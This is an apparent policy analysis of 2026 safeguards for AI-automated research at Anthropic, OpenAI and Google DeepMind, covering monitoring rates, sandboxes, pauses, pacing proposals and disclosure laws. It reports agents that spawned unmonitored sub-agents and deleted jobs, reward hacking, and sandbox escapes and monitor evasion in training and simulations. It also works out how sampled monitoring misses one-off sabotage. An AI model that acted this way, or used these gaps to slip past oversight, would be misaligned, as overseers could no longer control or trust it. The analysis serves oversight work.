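In early April, Anthropic began a security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. OpenAI wrote in August that it had reduced standing privileges too. Neither company has published how many accounts lost their access, so it is hard to tell how much a typical agent's permissions have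 narrowed.

Anthropic also had a failure at this step during ordinary internal work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

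Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. As of August 31, it was still building others to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This incident is more relevant to research automation than the hacking tests are, because nobody had removed the safeguards on purpose. An employee set a loosely defined task, and the safeguards did not apply to the agents that carried it out.

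### Where the agent runs its code

The agent will run the filter many times to test it. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits the damage faulty or malicious code can do.

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. It has also added network controls so that a single breach alone does not give access to the internet or other internal networks. The strictest rules cover all work that involves Astra or relates to hacking. As of August 18, OpenAI had "started implementing" these requirements, and a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments. The company was moving safety and alignment work first. This order is sensible because a long halt to that work would also delay the evidence OpenAI needs to restart the rest.

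Anthropic has typically run training and tests in sandboxes separate from the systems that serve customers. Since it developed Mythos Preview, it has also used its own models to look for weaknesses in these sandboxes. In August, it reviewed recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of a sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It found that models had exploited various configuration errors, but that none had compromised a system outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still fixing these errors at the end of August. It has moved its high-risk hacking tests to more strongly isolated environments.

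In August, Anthropic also introduced a classifier, a model that sorts activity into acceptable and suspicious, to detect attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now covers the higher-risk environments used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Most of that training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

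Anthropic says it uses either sandboxes or classifiers on "the most autonomous forms" of internal agent use, but it doesn't say what share of agent work this includes. These safeguards may not cover an agent that is writing a filter for an employee.

### What the monitors read

Most of Anthropic's monitoring of everyday agent work happens *offline*, meaning after the agent has acted. According to the newsletter SavvyMonk, earlier in the year it covered at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The August risk report, which covers the period to mid-July, gives separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic.

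| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning by agents in common agent software | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic use with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

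The effect of these rates depends on how often an agent misbehaves. If a monitor reads each action with probability *p*, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* suspicious actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 25% rate, the chance would be 94% for ten suspicious actions. At 0.2%, it would be 2% for ten and 18% for a hundred. The monitor would also have to recognise the problem.

Sampling therefore works much better against an agent that keeps misbehaving than against one that misbehaves once. A single altered line in the data filter could let bad training examples through, and a monitor would have at most a one in four chance of reading that change. Anthropic's monitoring of all reasoning in common agent software helps, because an agent that plans sabotage may write about it. However, the monitor does not see the prompt in those cases, so it may be hard to tell whether somebody asked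 for the change.

By August 31, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. It did not give new sampling rates, so it could still be reviewing only one action in 500 for a form of use it counts as covered. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that monitoring does not reach all agent use and is too easy to disable.

OpenAI used to monitor mainly the activities it considered riskiest, such as internal deployment of its best models and large reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

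OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Since August 7, it has also required the monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools. The new monitoring would therefore cover all of the data-filtering agent's work if the agent ran on Astra, but only training and tests if it ran on Sol. However, OpenAI says it already monitored its internal coding agents in other ways.

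As written, OpenAI's rule is stronger than Anthropic's sampling, but it is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. At that rate, a company spending $100 million on running its agents would pay another $20 million to monitor them. That seems a modest price for a company that lets agents change the training of its next model, but the expense gives competitors a reason to monitor less.

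### When a person steps in

Suppose a monitor detects that the agent has opened files unrelated to the filter. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to be at risk, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

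Pausing when in doubt is a good rule, because the people who want the work to continue must show that it is safe. But the two periods add up to an hour, and although that is short compared with a three-month training run, an agent can copy files in much less time. The 30 minutes for an alert is also a target, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets that target.

The classifier Anthropic uses in tests and training acts faster because it blocks an action before alerting a person. In everyday agent work, monitors raise many flags, and a second automated stage narrows them to the 50 or so cases that Anthropic's researchers read each week. If that stage wrongly discards a case, a person is unlikely to see it.

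People can also make the wrong decision after a warning. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept the environments in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Checking the finished work

Once the small model's results look good, the agent submits the filter for merging. By August, Anthropic was automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they merged, but it is unclear whether a data filter would count as infrastructure. Anthropic does not say that a person reads every change, and reading them all carefully would be a huge task because agents write more than 90% of the merged code. OpenAI does not discuss reviewing merged code in its August announcement.

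Anthropic has published more about how it checks the training itself. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after the model began *reward hacking*, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. By spring, it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. Every repaired environment now needs a new certification before a training run can use it.

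An experiment supports the case for this work. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated, or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It does not show that they caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic says it does not believe they were the only cause.

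The company has also stopped routinely checking a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a fair reason to save effort if the other reviews are good, but the results would also agree if the check and the reviews had the same blind spots. Planting some flawed examples to see whether they were caught would have been a better test. The filter for web pages affects an earlier stage of training, so all of these checks might miss a fault in it.

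### Testing and training the next agent

After the training run, the company could use the new model as its next research agent. *Alignment training* is meant to make such a model behave as its developers intend even when nobody is watching. OpenAI said in August that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It trains them to be more honest about their actions and less inclined to exploit weaknesses in tests and oversight. But in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A simulation may exaggerate what a model would do in ordinary work, but the result is a good reason not to rely on alignment training alone.

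Anthropic tests for alignment before it releases a significantly more capable model to the public. For internal models, Anthropic promised in its roadmap only to complete an audit "within a reasonable period" after deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete. A model used internally can affect its successor's training, so a misaligned model could influence that training before the audit is finished. This is already a practical problem because Anthropic has an internal-only model, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

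An earlier audit might not have been enough either. In September, Anthropic wrote that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents, including a badly configured security exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training but has not said what evidence would be enough.

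### What is known about Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, but it does not show which safeguards the company's research agents have today. The best public evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for the report, along with private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

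METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and let them remove or anonymise private details, so it is hard to say how much of the conclusion applies to Google in particular. Without figures like Anthropic's sampling rates, outsiders cannot estimate how likely Google would be to notice a sabotaged data filter.

### Progress on Anthropic's roadmap

Of the three companies, only Anthropic includes a public list of dated safety goals in its framework. The table tracks the seven goals from the May 5 list (Anthropic, 2026) to the October 19 update (Anthropic, 2026).

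| Goal in May | Target date | Position on October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of extreme security and of a way to verify model outputs | September 30, 2026 | Broadly met, but with little work on physical security |
| Better internal attacks on the company's own misuse filters | January 1, 2027 | Met early |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Met by July 8 |
| Training and testing Claude in line with its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired, partly met |
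| Central records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks by users | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic met three goals in five months, which is respectable. Its prototype for verifying outputs checks that they come from a particular set of model weights, which would help reveal tampering with a model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, and this has already caught one harmless fault. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

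Anthropic has not yet met the goal that matters most for research agents, which is to keep central records and monitor them with AI. The target date has not changed since May. Such records might have shown whether the agent on the sensitive cluster meant to delete other people's jobs.

The retired goal is a bigger concern because it contained the promise to audit internal models. The only part Anthropic explicitly plans to continue "at a minimum" is keeping the public constitution up to date. Anthropic also admits that it tested its alignment arguments less thoroughly than it had intended. It has probably not abandoned the audits, since the roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures it expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, but they no longer have a date.

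The timing is also tight. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. The monitoring goal is due at the start of that period, and the broad security improvements are due in July.

### Are safeguards often missing inside companies?

Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, who co-wrote the paper on intelligence explosions, told reporters on September 29 that companies often run their models internally without key safeguards. Chan said models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the incidents but did not name any.

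OpenAI had already conceded this about the Hugging Face test, and Anthropic had said that its models in the July incidents were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Anthropic argues that testers need reduced safeguards to measure what a model can do. That justifies removing the filters that make a model refuse to hack, since a model that refuses every task would look harmless, but it doesn't justify removing the monitoring, which can stop a dangerous action without changing the model's answers. Anthropic's new rules for testers require real-time monitoring even when the filters are off.

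Chan and Manning's claim is well supported for the tests, but less accurate for everyday research at Anthropic and OpenAI, where monitoring exists but has gaps. Those gaps can include important work, as with the agents on Anthropic's sensitive cluster.

### How practice compares with proposed minimums

After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed four measures in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. By the time agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering, the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. It should also tell governments about catastrophic risks and protect its AI software from well-resourced thieves before agents can, with little human help, rapidly improve themselves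 to the point where they could cause a catastrophe.

Clymer and colleagues say a company has automated "most" of its research if losing its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. That is true if agents more than double everyone's productivity. Kwa estimates a multiple of 2.5 for Anthropic, which means losing the agents would cut output per person by 60%. If the true multiple is 1.6, the loss would be about 38%, which is below the threshold. Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold, so it should already meet the minimum on understanding and detection.

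Anthropic has made progress towards understanding how it trains its models by reviewing its training environments, but its central records are unfinished. Its monitoring does not cover all use of sensitive clusters, where an agent could misuse the most computing power. OpenAI's new monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. Its announcement does not mention unauthorised training runs, the first example that Clymer and colleagues give of misused computing power. OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious activity is close to the incident response plan they recommend.

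The companies depart most from the proposal in how much they rely on AI to check AI. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not use AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Anthropic plans to have AI search its central records, and OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face incident "super, super unreliable". Some reliance on AI is unavoidable because people cannot review everything agents do. But the companies could show how often their monitors catch deliberately planted sabotage.

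AISI has begun to help with this by testing the internal monitors of frontier companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, on October 12, it set out the practices it considers most urgent and its plans to develop them with industry and others. If the practices still need developing, the standards that Clymer and colleagues called a bare minimum will be hard to meet in time. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices would take more than two years to prepare, so they would not be ready until after the date when Anthropic thinks its models might automate the work.

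## Delays and pauses in model development

A company can slow down until its safeguards are ready, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Each stopped only part of its work, mostly for a few weeks, and only OpenAI's August pause is clearly linked to a framework.

| Who and when | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use internet tools | Runs without such tools | Varied by job | No |
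| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical in hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many Astra jobs | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks for most reinforcement learning, longer for the rest | Arguably, for Astra |
| Anthropic, summer | Escapes during outside tests | Non-essential training in some environments | Other training | Mostly over by August 31 | No |
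| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape during training | Training, testing and tool use for the latest models | ChatGPT and the public API | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | No |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | At least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic, November | Weak filters against misuse | General release of new frontier models | Internal use | Until the filters improve | No |
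| Anthropic, November | No incident | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | Research with older models | 14 days per model | No |

### OpenAI's pauses

The break-in is a more likely cause of OpenAI's general two-week pause in reinforcement learning than the company's framework, which Fortune reported had committed it to pausing once a model reached Critical in hacking ability. OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. By August 18, it was describing the pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it had begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The framework better explains the extra restrictions on Astra.

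Those restrictions did not hold Astra back for long. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), at most five weeks after announcing its concern. OpenAI gave up more by delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it was still holding back on August 18 while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

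OpenAI gave up more in September, when it abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more alignment training. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported this in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), which also describes Anthropic's summer freeze. OpenAI's new safeguards had partly worked, since the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That condition lets OpenAI decide when the pause ends. Outsiders could not use it to tell whether training resumed because the safeguards were ready or because waiting had become too expensive.

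### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Anthropic delayed its next model without being prompted by an incident. It moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these measures, of which the delay is the main one, as voluntary first steps towards rules that Congress should impose on every frontier company.

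Anthropic's policy did not require any of this. Since February, when the company dropped its broader promise to pause, the policy has required delays only in certain competitive situations.

The pause in general release addresses a different risk from the other two measures. It limits what outsiders can do with a new model, but the company can still use the model to help build its successor. A long pause could also widen the gap between the models Anthropic can use and those available to the public. The 14-day wait is the only one of the three measures that directly limits AI research automation, and Anthropic calls it an experiment.

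Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. To settle the question, an outsider would need to see the training schedule from before the decision.

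### Why six weeks might buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) attributes this small effect mainly to Anthropic continuing its research while it delays the training run.

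During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods, and the January run can use whatever they find. But they would lose the help the new model would have given them in the meantime. If it would have made research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late would lose them 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. If it would have made research 50% faster, they would lose three weeks. The 6% is invented, and the group's model is much more detailed than this calculation, but the example shows how the loss depends on how much the new model would have sped up research.

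Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also covers only the delay to pretraining, so it leaves out the effect of moving staff from capabilities research to safety.

Waiting periods do better in the same forecasts because they apply to every new model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second milestone is delayed longer partly because a fixed wait holds back more progress as research speeds up. At ten times the normal speed, a two-week-old model is 20 weeks of ordinary progress behind.

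These forecasts have wide ranges, and the longer one generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In practice, a company could weaken such a rule by arguing that an improved model was not significantly more capable than the last one.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can reduce a company's sales and prestige without doing much to postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic also said it wanted time for security and alignment work. Six more weeks of that work before the run starts could be valuable even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Anthropic could show how valuable by publishing the standard it set for starting the run and the evidence that it met that standard.

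### What "pacing" means to different people

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, or of its riskiest parts. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an early scheme in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once notified, pause related work too. The developers resume only after analysing the danger, putting precautions in place and meeting certain safety thresholds. In the mildest version, participation is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

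In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it. IFP points out that the letter does not justify its claims in any detail, and that many different policies would satisfy the request.

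IFP's own version sets thresholds for the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. When a company exceeds one, the government gives it incentives to move resources to other work. Suppose the company with the data filter is spending 40 of its 100 units of computing power on automated research when it crosses a threshold. It might move 15 units to serving customers and 10 to making its research agents safer. It would still use all 100 units, and its models might still improve much faster than models do today.

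This answers the complaint that a pause wastes talent and expensive computers. But the two permitted uses can also advance the activity IFP wants to slow. Revenue from customers can pay for the next training run, and a repaired training environment may make a model more capable as well as better behaved. IFP also leaves the thresholds for later analysis, and how much the scheme slows that activity will depend on them.

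Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would go much further by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and favours slowing down enough to develop AI safely. Lifland, Amodei and IFP all support "pacing", but they use the term for policies that range from IFP's, which allows faster progress than today, to Lifland's, which begins with a pause.

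OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and suggested a way to measure it. The limit would rise as confidence in safety and alignment grew. Their proposal has fewer details than Amodei's and does not explain who would enforce the limit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

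### Perplexity as a yardstick

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the next two tokens of a text are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The average, found by multiplying the two and taking the square root, is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is

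perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

Companies usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the *loss*, which is about 1.39 in this example. Lower is better.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured these losses on its internal source code.

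A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. The gain multiplies with every token, so over 100 tokens of code the better model gives the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity is attractive partly because it has tracked progress even as models saturated many benchmarks. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it also reflects more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

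Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and arguing against using loss as the limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, the difference is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

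The omission would also change how companies behave. A company that could not improve its pretrained model would have a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning, the stage in which models have learned to cheat for rewards. It could also develop better training methods while it waited, then improve its models quickly once the limit rose. Kaplan's objection is serious because a rule meant to reduce misalignment could push companies towards the kind of training most likely to cause it.

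Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each such token a probability of *e*⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. That alone adds 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1, to the model's loss. A model that would have scored 0.7 then scores about 0.8 and appears to comply with a limit it should have broken. An auditor could catch this trick, but there would be subtler ones.

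Pachocki had already conceded several problems, including that loss is hard to compare across companies and does not account for advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low loss can go. Comparing it is hard because companies split text into tokens differently and would need a common test set that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's internal code cannot serve as that set unless OpenAI shares it, and a shared set could leak into training data.

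Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers an estimate of how much a limit would slow progress if companies complied with it. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a strict limit would cut a gain of 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, since companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and is unsure whether the result applies to closed models at all.

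Halving progress would still have a much larger effect than a single six-week delay to pretraining. Larsen and colleagues sensibly conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though other ways of pacing development would be better, and that it could be one part of a wider scheme. A perplexity limit should at least come with a second limit on what finished models can do, because otherwise o3 would count as no advance on GPT-4o.

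### Does slowing down alone mainly help rivals?

Anthropic argued against pausing alone when it dropped its promise to pause, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the careful company moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

That is a fair argument against stopping for good, but the trade-off is different for a short delay. Suppose six weeks of work on security and alignment raise the careful company's chance of success from 80% to 82%, and the delay has a probability *p* of letting the less careful rival, whose chance of success is 60%, get there first. The overall chance of success is then 82 − 22*p* per cent, so the delay is worthwhile if *p* is below about 9%. A company with a lead of several months could probably meet that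 condition, but one with a lead of only a week could not.

The AI Futures Project's estimate also weakens the argument that the delay helps rivals catch up. If research continues during the delay and dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, Anthropic's research should also fall behind by only a few days. It is hard to argue both that the delay achieves almost nothing and that it gives away Anthropic's lead. The company could still lose customers, but investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news.

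OpenAI also paused twice between July and September, and said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That month, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. Amodei's theory is that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices by example. OpenAI's essay of November 30 fits this theory but is weak evidence for it, because Pachocki had proposed shared limits eight days earlier and OpenAI had its own incidents to worry about.

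The argument about rivals is much stronger against a delay of many months. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a company that paused alone for a year could use up all of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the US has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter chip controls. Lifland's group thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. No lead of this size could cover that, so the group wants a deal with China. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

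## What companies must disclose, by promise and by law

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce their pauses in 2026, although no AI law required them to. No law in force in December 2026 requires AI companies to tell the public how much of their research AI does, how quickly their models are improving, or what their unreleased models can do. California and the European Union require large developers to manage severe risks and explain how they do it, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. The companies' voluntary reports contain more about research automation, but each company decides what to leave out.

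### The documents an outsider can read

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, one that is company policy and one that exists mainly to satisfy laws such as California's. OpenAI's are the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which appeared on May 28. Anthropic's are the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework.

| Document | When it appears | What it covers on research automation | Written for a law? |
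|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, Responsible Scaling Policy | When the company revises it | Thresholds and promised responses | No |
| System card | With a new model | Test results, and whether the model meets a threshold | It can double as a report that California requires |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, its safeguards, and why it is continuing | No |
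| Anthropic's roadmap | When goals change | Dated goals for monitoring, records and security | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Reviewed at least once a year | Self-improvement, as a form of loss of control | Yes |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Reviewed at least once a year | Sabotage and loss of control | Yes |

The Risk Reports are the most useful of these for following research automation. Each covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Under Anthropic's policy, these internal models include at least every one it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

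The schedule leaves gaps. A report may be up to 30 days out of date when it is published. If staff began using a new internal model the day after the report's cutoff date, and Anthropic took the full six months to publish its next report, outsiders could wait seven months to read about the model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed in public. But Anthropic's own determination could come well after staff start using the model.

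Anthropic can redact a report for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Since July, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object to a misleading redaction.

The policy guarantees an external review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and redactions prevent readers from judging Anthropic's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. The terms are good, because a reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, can have no financial interest in the company, and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. The weak part is the requirement that a model has crossed the threshold, because outsiders most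 need a review while Anthropic still says that none has. METR has already examined some of this evidence, but GovAI judges that the reports and the roadmap still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Which promises California can enforce

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law to impose these duties on frontier developers. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it (the act is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that breaks a promise in its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

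This only helps if the promise is in the document the law covers. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for California, but its promise to halt development at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework is less strict and lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development and internal use if the residual risk is acceptable. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model, it would break its promise in the Preparedness Framework but might not violate the framework that is legally enforceable.

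In that case, California could also invoke SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban also covers statements outside the official framework. A company can defend a statement by showing that it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, and this defense would probably protect a promise the company meant when it wrote it.

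A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. SB 53 would not stop a company from replacing required safeguards with recommendations, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy in February, as long as the company explained why.

OpenAI's legal framework treats research automation quite differently from its voluntary one. The legal framework counts self-improvement as one source of loss of control and grades models in three tiers. A model in the second tier has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection. A model in the third outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control. Speed is not a criterion for any tier, so a fivefold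 acceleration of research would not by itself move a model to a higher one.

The OpenAI document's scope is also narrow. It covers released models and, "in some cases," internal ones, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with evading oversight as just one example. An internal agent that staff misused, or that caused a disaster through an ordinary mistake, seems to be covered by the law but not by OpenAI's document.

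### The three laws side by side

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's official page for the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act instead sets broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can meet them.

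| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes, with fines possible since August 2 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ operations |
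| What the public gets | The framework, and a report with each release | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| What only officials get | Summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | The same | Full framework, model reports, incident reports |
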